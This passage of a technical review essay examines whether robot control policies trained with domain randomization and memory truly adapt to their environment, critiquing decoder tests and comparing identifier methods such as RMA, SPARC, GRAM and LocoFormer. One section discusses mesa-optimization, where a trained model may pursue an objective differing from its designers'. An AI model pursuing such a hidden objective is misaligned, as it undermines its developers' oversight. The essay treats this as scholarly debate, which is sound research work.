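The mass result may not be evidence that the policy's memory holds information about the cube's mass. The dividing line for the Rubik's cube was 90.2 grams, and the researchers drew masses uniformly from the range, so about 56% of the cubes should have been heavier than that. A decoder that always predicted "heavier" would have scored about 56% without using the memory.

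A finer decoder sorted cube sizes into eight equal intervals. An even guess among the eight has an uncertainty of 3 bits, and within 5 seconds the decoder's uncertainty had fallen by about 0.9 bits. This is roughly equivalent to narrowing the range of possible widths from 17 or 18 millimetres to about 9. The researchers note that the first flip takes about as long, and that the policy speeds up after it. The timing is consistent with adaptation, but the speedup could also come from the starting position, since the first flip usually improves the grip as well.

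The uncertainty levelled off at about 2 bits. Akkaya and colleagues take this as a sign that policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. But they trained this decoder only on memories from 4.8 seconds into the trial. If the memory represents size differently later, the decoder may miss information that is still there. The measure also reflects how confident the decoder was, which may differ from how often it was right.

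The 2018 block-turning policy gave a similar result. After 5 seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

### Does readability rise with wider randomization?

If wide randomization makes policies adapt, policies trained on wider ranges should store more about their environment. Akkaya and colleagues tested this with four block-turning policies, using decoders to predict the block's size from each policy's memory 4.8 seconds into a trial. The predictions were correct 68% of the time for the small ADR policy, 75% for the medium, 79% for the large and 83% for the XL. The standard errors were between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points, so the overall rise is clear.

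It isn't clear that wider ranges made the block's size more readable, because the policies with higher ADR entropy had also trained for longer. In the experiments of Lambrechts and colleagues, the information in a network's memory grew with training although the variety of the tasks did not change. It grew even when the researchers fed the network histories produced by random actions. Longer training alone could therefore explain the increase in readability.

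The test may also have been easier for the XL policy. If the researchers tested each policy on blocks from its own final range, the XL policy's blocks differed more in size than the small policy's, and large differences are easier to detect.

The 2018 policy casts some doubt on the idea that ADR was needed. Engineers set its training ranges by hand, and block sizes varied by only 5% either way. In the 2019 decoder tests, block sizes varied by about 16%, yet decoders predicted size from the older policy's memory about as accurately as from the memories of the large and XL ADR policies. The comparison is rough because the simulators differed and the decoders may have too.

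### Information that is readable but unused

Akkaya and colleagues consider the decoder results strong evidence of meta-learning, because training never gave the policy the values of these parameters or rewarded it for storing them. But a network can store information it never uses. The policy's inputs include the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and the distance between the fingertips gripping the cube depends on its width. Any network that retains recent inputs may therefore retain a good clue to the cube's size.

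Mikulik and colleagues checked for this by also decoding untrained networks, but the OpenAI tests did not. Their closest equivalent is the small ADR policy, which was trained on narrow ranges, and decoding its memory was already 68% accurate.

*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* compares recurrent walking policies for the robot Cassie trained with and without randomized physics. The researchers trained decoders on 40,000 examples of each policy's memory and tested them on 10,000 more. For most physics parameters, the decoders did no better on the policies trained with randomization. Training with one fixed set of physics does not reward a policy for identifying its environment, so its memory must have held this information as a by-product of walking.

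The exception was the centre of mass of Cassie's pelvis. Decoders recovered far more information about it from the policies trained with randomization, with an average error of 1.77 millimetres. This difference is better evidence than high accuracy alone because it suggests that randomized training led the network to store this quantity. It doesn't show that the stored value affected how the robot walked.

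Akkaya and colleagues argue that some parameters are easier to decode than others because they matter more to the policy. Their decoders predict mass better from the block-turning policy than from the Rubik's cube policy. The researchers point out that the first policy tosses the block around, so it has to match its force to the mass, while the second turns the cube slowly to keep the faces aligned. This is plausible, but tossing an object also reveals more about its mass than turning it slowly does. Policies that depend more on mass may therefore also get more evidence about it, and the decoder results can't separate the two explanations.

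### Evidence from the real hand

All the measured tests took place in simulation. For the real hand, the researchers offer only impressions. One is that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after it had been stuck on a rotation for a while. They suggest that it might have forgotten how the cube behaves during a flip, because it had seen an almost motionless cube for several seconds. This fits badly with their suggestion, in the broken-joint test, that information from the first ten flips, which take more than 40 seconds, might be locked in. A network could forget some things quickly and retain others, but there are simpler explanations for the drops. For example, a cube that is hard to rotate may already be in a bad grip.

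The robotics researcher Alex Irpan (2019) thought OpenAI deserved more credit for its analysis of the policy's behaviour and memory, but stressed how much the result owed to a carefully built simulator. On a simplified cube that could turn in only two ways, better modelling of the finger joints raised the average number of successful rotations on the real hand from 4.8 to 14.3. If the policy could have adapted to errors in the old finger model, the correction should have mattered less. As an example of such a limit, Irpan notes that randomizing friction or mass in a simulator without magnetism would never reproduce the motion of two magnets.

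Speed on the real hand doesn't show whether the policy adapts either. The best policy took about 6.6 seconds per flip there, longer than even its first flip in simulation. But the real trials also mixed flips with rotations, which may leave the cube in worse positions, so the two times aren't strictly comparable. Wiping the memory during a real trial and comparing the next few flips with those in undisturbed trials would test whether the memory helps outside the simulator. This would need no new equipment, but because the results vary so much, it might need many more than ten trials.

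### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The disturbance tests need other policies for comparison, such as a memoryless policy, which could go through the same 50 flips. If it also sped up, the position of the cube would explain that part of the Rubik's cube policy's improvement. If it also slowed down when the physics changed, the jolt would explain part of the slowdown.

An informed policy with the same kind of memory would also be useful for comparison. Because this policy is told the physics, a memory wipe would erase only its estimate of the current state and its record of recent movements. If the ordinary policy lost more time after a wipe than the informed one, the extra time would measure the value of what the ordinary policy had learned about its environment.

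Swapping memories would give a more direct answer. Take two environments, A with a small cube and B with a large one, and let the policy handle each for a while in separate runs. Then put the hand and cube into a standard position in A and give the policy a memory from another run in A, or one from B. Do the same in B. None of these memories matches the current position exactly, so the policy loses track of its movements in every case. Write $T_{ij}$ for the average time of the next flip in environment $i$ with a memory from environment $j$. The benefit of having the right memory is

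$$\Delta=\tfrac12\big[(T_{AB}+T_{BA})-(T_{AA}+T_{BB})\big].$$

Suppose flips in A take 4.0 seconds with a memory from A and 4.6 with one from B, and flips in B take 5.0 seconds with a memory from B and 5.2 with one from A. Then $\Delta$ is 0.4 seconds. The formula cancels out the slower flips in B, and it would also cancel out a general advantage of memories from one environment. A positive $\Delta$ would show that a memory improves performance specifically in the environment it came from. If $\Delta$ were close to zero, the memory could still be useful, but probably for tracking the state.

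In the third experiment, researchers could alter the policy's memory just enough for the decoder to predict a large cube instead of a small one, then check whether the fingers open wider. If they do, the policy probably uses the stored size. As a control, equally large changes to the memory that don't alter the decoder's prediction should not have the same effect. Researchers would also need to measure whether the altered memory makes the policy perform better with large cubes and worse with small ones, because a changed movement isn't necessarily an improvement.

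A network may mix a lasting property such as size with details of the current movement, so that changing one disturbs the other. *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters* (2022) describes a way to train a network to keep them separate. The network predicts the next state of an environment with hidden parameters. During training, it makes each prediction twice, once with its memory from the right moment and once with its memory from a random moment in the same run. Only information that stays true for the whole run helps with the second prediction, so the memory learns to hold lasting features. If a robot policy were built on such a memory, researchers could erase the policy's stored information about the physics without disrupting its tracking of the cube.

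Later studies carried out parts of this programme, but on other systems. The Cassie study, for example, compared memories from training with and without randomization, but its decoder test did not alter the memory to see how the robot would respond. For OpenAI's hand, the published tests make it likely that the policy stored the cube's size and that its memory helped it flip the cube faster, but they don't establish that storing the size caused the faster flips.

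### A learned learning algorithm or a filter?

Even if the experiments confirmed adaptation, people could still disagree about what to call it. OpenAI's slides on the 2018 hand equate a distribution of environments plus memory with meta-learning, which suggests that training has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network. A more modest description is that the network contains what engineers call a filter, a rule that updates an estimate of an unknown quantity with each new reading.

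The two descriptions can fit the same network. In the coin task, a network that counts heads and tails is learning about the coin and also applying a fixed filter with two numbers in its memory. Akkaya and colleagues' definition of meta-learning would include such a filter, because it requires only that the policy update its belief about the dynamics.

The choice of words matters more in AI safety because of a concern that training might produce a model that is itself an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines when this will happen and what objective such a model will pursue. Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the idea, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself carries out optimization, and that its objective might differ from the one its designers used in training. A robot policy that had learned its own reinforcement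 learning algorithm might seem to be an early example.

The argument was sharpest over a related result from DeepMind, where researchers including the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on series of similar tasks. The networks kept improving at new tasks after their weights were fixed. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, described this as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. It listed three conditions: memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy met all three, and people in the wider debate cited it as another example.

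In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the result followed from the basic theory of partly observed problems, in which a well-trained policy with memory naturally improves as it sees more. Shah accepted that it was reasonable to call this a separate learning algorithm, but did not think the result should have surprised anyone. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new, and added that it was not evidence about the network's internal structure and therefore not really evidence of mesa-optimization.

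Another commenter suggested that the internal process might be simple. In one of the DeepMind tasks, the network had to learn which of two images brought a reward. It could do well by picking at random 10% of the time and otherwise choosing the image that had earned the most reward over the last ten steps. A network following this rule wouldn't need to consider possible plans or evaluate them against a goal.

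A reply in the same discussion said that researchers in this field mean something more sophisticated, called amortized Bayesian inference. Training finds a good way to update beliefs and builds it into the weights, so the network can then update its beliefs quickly as each observation arrives. The coin and bandit experiments by Mikulik and colleagues support this account for small tasks. But a network that works this way needs only a summary of the evidence and a rule for acting on it, which is close to a filter attached to a controller.

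OpenAI's decoders found the approximate size of a cube, which a policy could use simply by opening its fingers wider. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 conference presentation, gives stronger evidence of internal optimization in a different network, which learned to plan through reinforcement learning. It identifies the plans inside the network, the model the network used to predict the results of actions, and something like an estimate of how good each outcome would be. The presentation describes the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

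For robotics, the more useful question is how far the adaptation extends. A filter that estimates size, friction and motor strength can handle only new values of those properties, or problems that resemble them. A more general learner could also cope with kinds of change that were absent from training. Disabling a joint may not distinguish the two if training varied motor strength, because a filter could treat the disabled joint as one with an extremely weak motor. A better test would introduce an effect unlike anything in training and measure whether the policy with memory improved more over the trial than a memoryless policy did.

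## Comparisons with policies built to identify their environment

If plain domain randomization already produced full adaptation, adding a component built to identify the environment would improve a policy only slightly. Researchers have tested such components since at least 2017. Their comparisons can show whether plain randomization produces full adaptation only if the plain policy also has memory, and if they include a policy that is given information about the environment, to measure how much that information helps.

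### A separate estimator

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) first trained a policy network by reinforcement learning, with the true environment parameters as an input. They then trained a second network to estimate those parameters from the last few states and actions. After training, the policy used the estimates instead of the true values.

The estimator did badly at first because it had trained only on movements that the policy made with correct parameters. A wrong estimate made the policy move in ways the estimator had not seen, which led to more wrong estimates. Yu and colleagues therefore let the policy act on the estimates and retrained the estimator on the resulting data, with the true parameters as labels. After a few rounds, the policy and estimator together did nearly as well as the informed policy on four simulated tasks.

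Only one of these tasks, balancing two linked poles on a cart, included a comparison with a plain randomized policy. That policy had no memory, so the comparison can't show whether a plain policy with memory would have needed the estimator. Yu and colleagues mention that other researchers had already trained a recurrent network to control a similar pole of unknown length without an estimator.

Keeping the estimate separate makes it easy to test whether the policy uses it. In one experiment, a one-legged robot hopped along a track whose friction was 0.9 except on one ten-metre stretch. When the researchers fixed the policy's friction input at 0.9, the robot did worse than it did with the estimator. The estimate therefore improved the robot's behaviour, an effect that OpenAI's decoder tests could not establish for the size of the cube.

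### Teachers and students

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal in two stages. First, a teacher policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, with access to the friction, the forces on the robot's feet, the shape of the nearby ground and any outside pushes. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions, and the teacher's internal summary of this extra information, from up to two seconds of the robot's own joint and body readings. The student controlled the robot during this stage, and the action the teacher would have taken in each situation was the training target.

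Lee and colleagues' plain baseline had memory: it was a student network with a 0.4-second history, trained directly by reinforcement learning with the same reward as the teacher. It failed to learn to balance and walk, although the same network succeeded when it imitated the teacher. This shows that a teacher can make learning much easier. But a policy that can't stay upright isn't hedging, so the result is little evidence of what a well-trained plain policy would do. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives a general reason for using teachers, which is that reinforcement learning from scratch is slow and difficult when a complex policy takes a long history as input. Still, Peng and colleagues' recurrent puck policy and LocoFormer both learned without a teacher.

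Lee and colleagues also varied the student's memory from 0.02 to 2 seconds. This made little difference on even slopes. On steps, students with short memories often failed when their hind legs reached the step, while those with longer memories lifted their hind legs higher. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, the student with the longest memory drifted 35.5% less than the one with the shortest. Remembering a recent collision or detecting a push is closer to state estimation than to identifying the environment. The researchers also describe the student's gait as fairly conservative, which they attribute to the robot having no cameras and needing to feel out the ground with its body.

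Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) simplified this design in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). A single walking policy receives the robot's current state, its last action and eight numbers that summarize the environment. During reinforcement learning, an encoder computes these numbers from 17 true values, including the robot's load, the strength of each motor and the friction. A second network, the student, then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement, rather than to copy actions, and replaces the encoder on the real robot.

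In simulated tests, the parameters changed about once a second and could fall slightly outside the training ranges. The informed policy succeeded in 76.2% of episodes, rapid motor adaptation in 73.5%, and a plain randomized policy in 62.4%. Rapid motor adaptation closed about four fifths of the gap between the plain and informed policies. Kumar and colleagues describe the plain policy as very conservative, but it had no memory beyond its last action.

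State estimation is a less plausible explanation here than in most comparisons between policies with and without memory, because the estimating network learned to reproduce a summary of the environment. That summary included the height of the ground under the robot but not the robot's speed. A trial on an oily plastic sheet also fits the view that the network identifies the environment. Two of its eight estimates changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed after the robot's gait recovered, as an estimate of friction should.

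An identifier can also make a policy worse. When Kumar and colleagues had a network estimate the 17 values themselves, success fell to 56.5%, below the plain policy's rate. Different combinations of parameters can affect movement in the same way, so a network may be unable to recover the exact values, and the policy doesn't need them. In the most relevant comparison here, the researchers gave the history directly to the walking policy. They report unnatural gaits and poor performance, but no figures.

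### One policy for 500 racing cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, made the missing comparison in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They trained policies on about 400 cars, drawing a new one for each episode, and kept the 100 or so most unusual cars for testing. Their method, SPARC, resembles rapid motor adaptation but trains the teacher and the student at the same time. The student drives and regularly copies the teacher's layers that don't process the car's true properties.

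The table shows lap times in the kinds of car used in training, divided by the game's built-in driver's time in the same car. Lower numbers are faster, and a car that never finished a lap counts as 2. In the last column, the policies drove a single car whose power and mass varied by up to 25%.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross | Varied power and mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
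| Plain, memoryless | 0.993 | 1.020 | 0.932 | 0.992 |
| Plain, with history | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.929 | 0.987 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 1.005 | 1.109 | 0.945 | 0.981 |
| SPARC | 1.000 | 1.025 | 0.943 | 0.981 |
| Informed | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.981 |

With many car models, the plain policy with history beat both identifiers on all three tracks. It closed 55% to 68% of the gap between the memoryless and informed policies, while both identifiers were slower than the memoryless policy. There was little to gain from identifying the car, since on two of the tracks the informed policy was less than half a percent faster than the memoryless one. A car's current motion may already reveal much of what a driver needs to know about it.

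The result was different when power and mass varied, in an appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. Both identifiers matched the informed policy, while the plain policy with history closed only about half the gap, so plain randomization with memory fell short of full adaptation by about 0.6% of the lap time. Two varying quantities may be easier to summarize than the many features that distinguish 400 cars. Grooten and colleagues also suspect that having to choose one version of the teacher for the student to copy hurts rapid motor adaptation. They trained each kind of policy only three times.

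SPARC had a clearer advantage on the unusual cars, completing laps with 98.1% of them at Grand Valley and 89.0% at the Nürburgring, compared with 92.6% and 86.7% for the plain policy with history. But the plain policy was slightly faster on the short rallycross track.

An update to the game in March 2025 then changed its physics. Without retraining, the plain policy with history slowed from 0.993 to 1.110 in familiar cars at Grand Valley, SPARC from 0.996 to 1.023, and the informed policy from 0.988 to 0.998. The researchers take SPARC's advantage over the plain policy as a sign that it can adapt. But the informed policy slowed least, and it couldn't have detected the new physics because it had no history and no information about the update. Training with the true car properties may produce a way of driving that tolerates such changes, and SPARC may share this benefit without having identified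 the new physics.

### When the controls are reversed

Identifying the environment should help most where no single strategy works. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks of this kind in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. In several, a hidden switch reverses the motors, so the same command has the opposite effect, as with the boat whose rudder may be wired in reverse.

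One method summarizes recent movements and passes the summary to a hypernetwork, a network that produces some of the weights of other networks. These weights go into the policy, into the network that scores the policy's actions, and into a model that predicts the next state. The summarizing step and the hypernetwork are trained only on that model's errors. In test environments with new parameter values, the method outperformed plain domain randomization by an average of 58.1%.

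The 58.1% figure is weak evidence about plain randomization with memory, because the plain policy apparently had none. When the controls may be either normal or reversed, a policy without memory has to do badly in at least one of those cases. The study also trained a recurrent policy, Amago-2, which would make a fairer comparison, but the figure doesn't refer to it. Each policy trained on only 20 parameter settings, few enough for a network to learn to recognize them individually.

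The new method also beat a policy that received the true parameters as an extra input, by 11.5%, so better information can't explain its advantage. A network that receives the position of the switch still has to learn to reverse its commands accordingly, whereas a hypernetwork can change the policy's weights directly. Benad and colleagues prove that this lets a hypernetwork exactly represent some functions that the ordinary design cannot. An informed policy may therefore do poorly because it uses that information poorly.

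*DADP* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates knowing the environment from using that knowledge. Its diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, learned from recordings of specialists, each trained in one simulated environment, rather than by reinforcement learning across randomized environments. A separate encoder learned to summarize the environment from movements recorded in one episode by helping to predict the next state in another, so that it would pick up only lasting properties.

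For a simulated two-legged walker, a simple classifier identified the environment from this summary 99.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% when the encoder was trained instead on the steps just before the prediction. But a policy that received the better summary as an ordinary input scored 3,394, while a policy without any summary scored 3,722. Building the summary into the noise-removal process raised the score to 3,991. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, the full method scored 4,100 and the policy without a summary scored 3,509.

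The specialists averaged 7,101 on the walker, and even an encoder trained on the true parameters raised the policy's score only to 4,014. Most of the shortfall on this robot therefore came from something other than the policy's failure to recognize the environment. As in the hypernetwork study, the plain policy apparently chose its actions from the current state alone, so these gains don't measure what an identifier adds to a policy with memory.

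*Latent Adaptation of Foundation Policies for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Da, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of adaptation. The method first trains a general policy on recorded movements, with a vector that selects among the policy's skills. In a new environment, it collects a small batch of data with rewards, calculates a suitable vector, and refines that vector by training a small additional network. The policy's weights stay fixed, but because the method needs this extra training, it does not adapt within an episode in the sense used here.

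### A policy that adapts and hedges on purpose

The identifiers described so far always produce an estimate, even when the environment is unlike anything in training. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that can fall back on a cautious gait in such environments. As in rapid motor adaptation, the policy receives an eight-number summary of the environment, which a second network estimates from the last 16 steps (about a third of a second).

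To measure its uncertainty, GRAM computes the estimate eight times, each time with different random numbers as an extra input. During training, the network learns to give the right summary whatever the random numbers are. The eight estimates should therefore agree on histories like those in training and may differ on unfamiliar ones. If $\hat\mu$ is their average and $s$ their total variance, the policy receives

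$$\hat z=\alpha\hat\mu+(1-\alpha)z_{\text{rob}},\qquad \alpha=e^{-\beta\max(s-\delta,\,0)},$$

where $z_{\text{rob}}$ is a fixed vector of zeros that stands for caution. Queeney and colleagues set $\delta$ so that 90% of the variances in the training environments fall below it. In those cases $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy uses the estimate alone. They chose $\beta$ so that $\alpha$ falls to 0.01 at the level that only 1% of the variances exceed. Halfway between the two levels, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

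The policy learns the cautious gait by training with $z_{\text{rob}}$ while an adversary pushes the robot in whatever direction most lowers its return. In the rest of its training, the policy receives the true summary and faces no adversary. The simulation alternates between these two conditions, so a single episode can contain both.

GRAM's measure of uncertainty detects unfamiliar histories, but it may not detect familiar ones that reveal little about the environment. For example, when a robot has just started to move, its history may be consistent with both ice and dry ground. If such histories were common in training, all eight estimates should be close to the same average of the summaries for ice and dry ground. The variance is then low, and GRAM uses this average instead of its cautious gait. GRAM therefore hedges against environments outside its training, but not necessarily against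 uncertainty about which training environment the robot is in.

Queeney and colleagues trained all their policies on flat ground, with up to 3 kilograms of extra load and randomized friction, motor strength and joint-angle errors. The table gives simulated returns on a scale from 0 to 1. The "near" tests included a 6-kilogram load and a 5-degree slope, and the "far" tests included a 9-kilogram load and a 10-degree slope. Both sets also included rough ground and a frozen joint.

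| Policy | Training range | Near | Far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Teacher–student | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the fallback | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Inside the training range, the teacher–student policy gained almost nothing over plain randomization. Queeney and colleagues don't say whether the plain policy had a history, and they give no score for an informed policy, so the plain policy may have adapted, or these variations may have required little adaptation. The loss from hedging is clearer with adversarial training, which lowered the return by 0.06 inside the range compared with plain randomization and raised it by 0.16 in the far tests.

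GRAM combined most of the advantages of both, but its fallback contributed little. The last row shows a policy with the same mixed training that always uses the estimate. It scored 0.55 in the far tests, so the mixed training accounts for about four fifths of GRAM's gain there over the ordinary teacher–student policy. The fallback added only 0.03 in those tests and slightly lowered the return in the others.

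Whether caution helps also depends on the training range. When the researchers extended the range of training loads to 9 kilograms, the teacher–student policy handled that load best, and adversarial training made the robot more cautious than necessary. GRAM's uncertainty was now low because the load was familiar, so it used its estimates and performed about as well as the teacher–student policy.

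The researchers also ran 105 trials on a real robot, without the plain policy. In four moderate tests, the other three policies covered the 6 metres in every trial. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, adversarial training 8.7 and the teacher–student policy 9.4. In three harder tests, with a 9-kilogram load, a slippery board and a ramp onto foam, GRAM succeeded in all 15 trials, adversarial training in 12 and the teacher–student policy in 2. The adversarially trained robot failed when its wide, cautious gait got it stuck. The teacher–student policy often failed when the surface changed during a trial.

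### What an informed teacher can't teach

A teacher that knows the environment parameters never needs to explore, so a student that only imitates it is not trained to explore. This problem is known as the imitation gap. *SleepWalking* (2026), a study of walking without cameras, argues more generally that imitation may restrict a student to the information and behaviour that its teacher represents.

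The floor on which a fast step may cause a fall shows how much reward this can lose. Suppose the robot can also stop and rub a foot on the ground, which earns 0 for that step and reveals whether the floor is slippery. The best policy does this once and then walks at the right speed for nine steps. It earns 9 on a grippy floor and 3.6 on a slippery one, or 6.3 on average. The informed teacher walks fast on grippy floors and slowly on slippery ones, and it never rubs its foot because that would only waste a step.

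A student that copies the teacher never sees this test. Until it has evidence about the floor, it best matches the teacher by walking fast half the time. On grippy floors, fast walking soon proves safe, and the student's return is about 9.4. On slippery floors, it almost always falls, and its return is about −4.6. The average is 2.4, so perfect imitation can be worse than hedging by always walking slowly, which returns 4.

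The gap is smaller if the teacher's ordinary actions are informative and mistakes do little harm. On the floor without falls, the same student eventually tries a fast step and learns from it, averaging about 6.0, compared with 6.3 for the best policy. Letting the student control the robot during training, as Lee and colleagues did, doesn't close the gap, because the teacher still never demonstrates a test. SPARC has the same limitation, since its student learns to reproduce a summary of the car and takes its other layers from an informed teacher.

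One remedy is to continue training the student by reinforcement learning, or to combine imitation with reward from the start. The student can then discover that rubbing its foot on the floor raises its return, although it also has to learn to use the result. Another is to do without a teacher and give the true parameters only to the network that scores the policy's actions, as Peng and colleagues did. To reward exploration reliably, that network should also take account of the policy's history, because otherwise it can't distinguish a policy that has tested the floor from one that hasn't. A third is to reward the policy directly for gathering information, as Margolis and colleagues did.

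The results so far suggest that the imitation gap reduces performance only slightly in ordinary walking and driving. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the student succeeded only 2.7 percentage points less often than the informed policy. In the tests with varied power and mass, the student and informed policies had nearly the same lap times. If the informed policies were close to the best possible, exploratory actions could have added little in either case. The gap should matter more in tasks where a robot has to take extra actions to get information, such as lifting a box slightly to judge its weight before carrying it.

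## Trials on robots and damage outside the training range

Researchers mostly tested the identifying policies on loads, cars and surfaces similar to those used in training. A robot that loses half a leg may be unlike anything in its policy's training. The policy has no stored solution for such a body, and a compromise that works across the training range may fail outside it. If the robot still recovers, its policy may have adapted to the damage, but ordinary feedback can also produce a recovery.

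### Recovering without adapting

Feedback means correcting whatever error the current readings show. Suppose a memoryless policy keeps a drone at a set height by adding 1 newton of thrust for every 10 centimetres the drone sinks. If someone puts a 1-newton weight on top, the drone sinks 10 centimetres and then stays there. It has recovered, but the policy has learned nothing about the weight. A policy with memory could notice that the error persists and keep adding thrust until the drone is back at its old height. (A memoryless policy could do this too if its inputs include its own last command, because it could raise the thrust slightly from the previous value at every step.)

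Feedback can also cope with serious damage. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters that could weaken, die or jam open. During training, the network that scored the policy's actions received the true condition of the thrusters, but the policy did not. When four thrusters failed partway through an episode, a memoryless policy still reached its goal 61.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a recurrent policy and 75.5% for a policy that received the true faults.

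Memory therefore closed only a quarter of the gap between the memoryless and informed policies. The memoryless policy recovered because it had learned a way of steering that corrected the platform's drift under many different faults, all of kinds that occurred in training. The paper calls this online adaptation, but the policy was not adapting, even though a video of the platform recovering from a sudden fault would look much like adaptation.

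### LocoFormer's training and memory

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one walking policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The generator varied the joints and their order along each leg, and the simulator randomized properties such as mass, balance, motor gains and joint limits over much wider ranges than usual. The generator did not use the exact measurements of any robot on the market. All the robots shared one long list of possible joints, and each used only the entries that applied to it.

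In each training episode, the policy gets a practice period of random length and then a final trial on the same robot. If the robot falls during practice, the simulator starts a new trial but the policy keeps its memory. Training maximizes the reward from all $k$ trials together:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{\,t+H_{i-1}}\,r_{i,t}\Big].$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $i$, $H_{i-1}$ is the number of steps in the earlier trials, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A fall can now increase the total weighted reward if it helps the policy walk in the next trial, as in the two-trial version of the slippery floor. The size of this benefit depends on $\gamma$. At 50 steps per second, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 reduces the weight of a reward five seconds away to 8%, while a $\gamma$ of 0.999 reduces it only to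 78%.

The policy's network is a Transformer-XL, which divides its history into segments and saves its internal results from the previous segment. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, information from up to 896 steps earlier, or about 18 seconds, can affect the current action. On a real robot, the network receives only the last 255 steps directly, about five seconds, and older information is available only through the saved results. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot.

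### Scores on ten unfamiliar robots

Liu and colleagues then evaluated LocoFormer in simulation on models of ten real robots that it had not trained on. Each robot was tested on rough ground in 1,000 environments with strong randomization and scored from 0 to 1 on the distance it covered towards a random goal.

One comparison policy was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, trained the same way as LocoFormer. Another was a transformer that received the body's dimensions but could look back only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds. The specialists were transformers, each trained directly on the robot in question.

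| Policy | Five bipeds | Three quadrupeds | Two wheeled robots | All ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GRU | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Short memory, with body dimensions | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Specialists | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer achieved most of its score without any practice, but it may still have adapted substantially. It began each test without a description of the robot's body and could have identified the body in the first few seconds of walking. Alternatively, its first movements might suit most robots, or the joint readings might immediately show what kind of body the robot has. The score without practice can't distinguish between these explanations.

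The gain from practice averages only 0.02, but it is better evidence of adaptation because only the history differs between the runs with and without practice. The policy and the robot are the same. State estimation is an unlikely explanation, because memories of an earlier trial contain no information about how fast the robot is moving after a restart. The largest gain was on TRON1, a biped without ankle joints, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. In one example, it fell in its early trials but was walking steadily by the fourth.

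The policy might still work better with a full memory than with an empty one, whatever the memory contains. Swapping memories between robots, like the swap between small and large cubes, would test this. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly recommends changing only the evidence a robot receives and checking whether its behaviour changes appropriately.

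In a harder test, Liu and colleagues doubled the amount of randomization and measured how long generated robots stayed up during six-second trials. All four types of robot stayed up longer after more practice, and even a short practice period helped substantially. Doubling a parameter's range leaves about half of its values inside the old range. If ten parameters vary independently, only about one robot in a thousand is inside the old range on all ten, so most of these robots were probably outside the training range on at least one parameter.

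### What the comparison says about memory

The short-memory policy did nearly as well as LocoFormer on several robots, and slightly better on the A1 quadruped. About four fifths of its overall shortfall came from TRON1, its wheeled version and the Berkeley Humanoid. On TRON1 it scored only 0.07. A second of memory is apparently enough for many bodies if the policy is given their dimensions, but far too little for others. The two policies differ in both memory length and the information they receive, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of either alone.

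The GRU's memory could in principle span a whole episode, yet it did much worse than the short-memory transformer, which shows that having some memory is not enough to do well. The GRU's score of 0.15 on bipeds suggests that it had not learned to make them walk properly, so this result is poor evidence about hedging.

A recurrent policy that fails on a damaged robot might succeed with different training. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found that recurrent policies succeeded at most 4.0% of the time with four failed thrusters when the scoring network was not given information about the faults. When the scoring network was given that information, the same kind of GRU succeeded 70.2% of the time. LocoFormer's advantage may likewise come partly from its network being easier to train. Training the same transformer on single trials would show how much it gained from counting reward across several trials.

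The researchers also examined the network's internal activity during 4,096 runs with four humanoid bodies. The average activity of its second layer was similar for all four bodies during the first second but had formed separate clusters by the fifth. This is consistent with the network gradually identifying each body but, as in the decoder tests, the activity may only reflect the body's recent movements.

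### Locked knees, stilts and shortened legs

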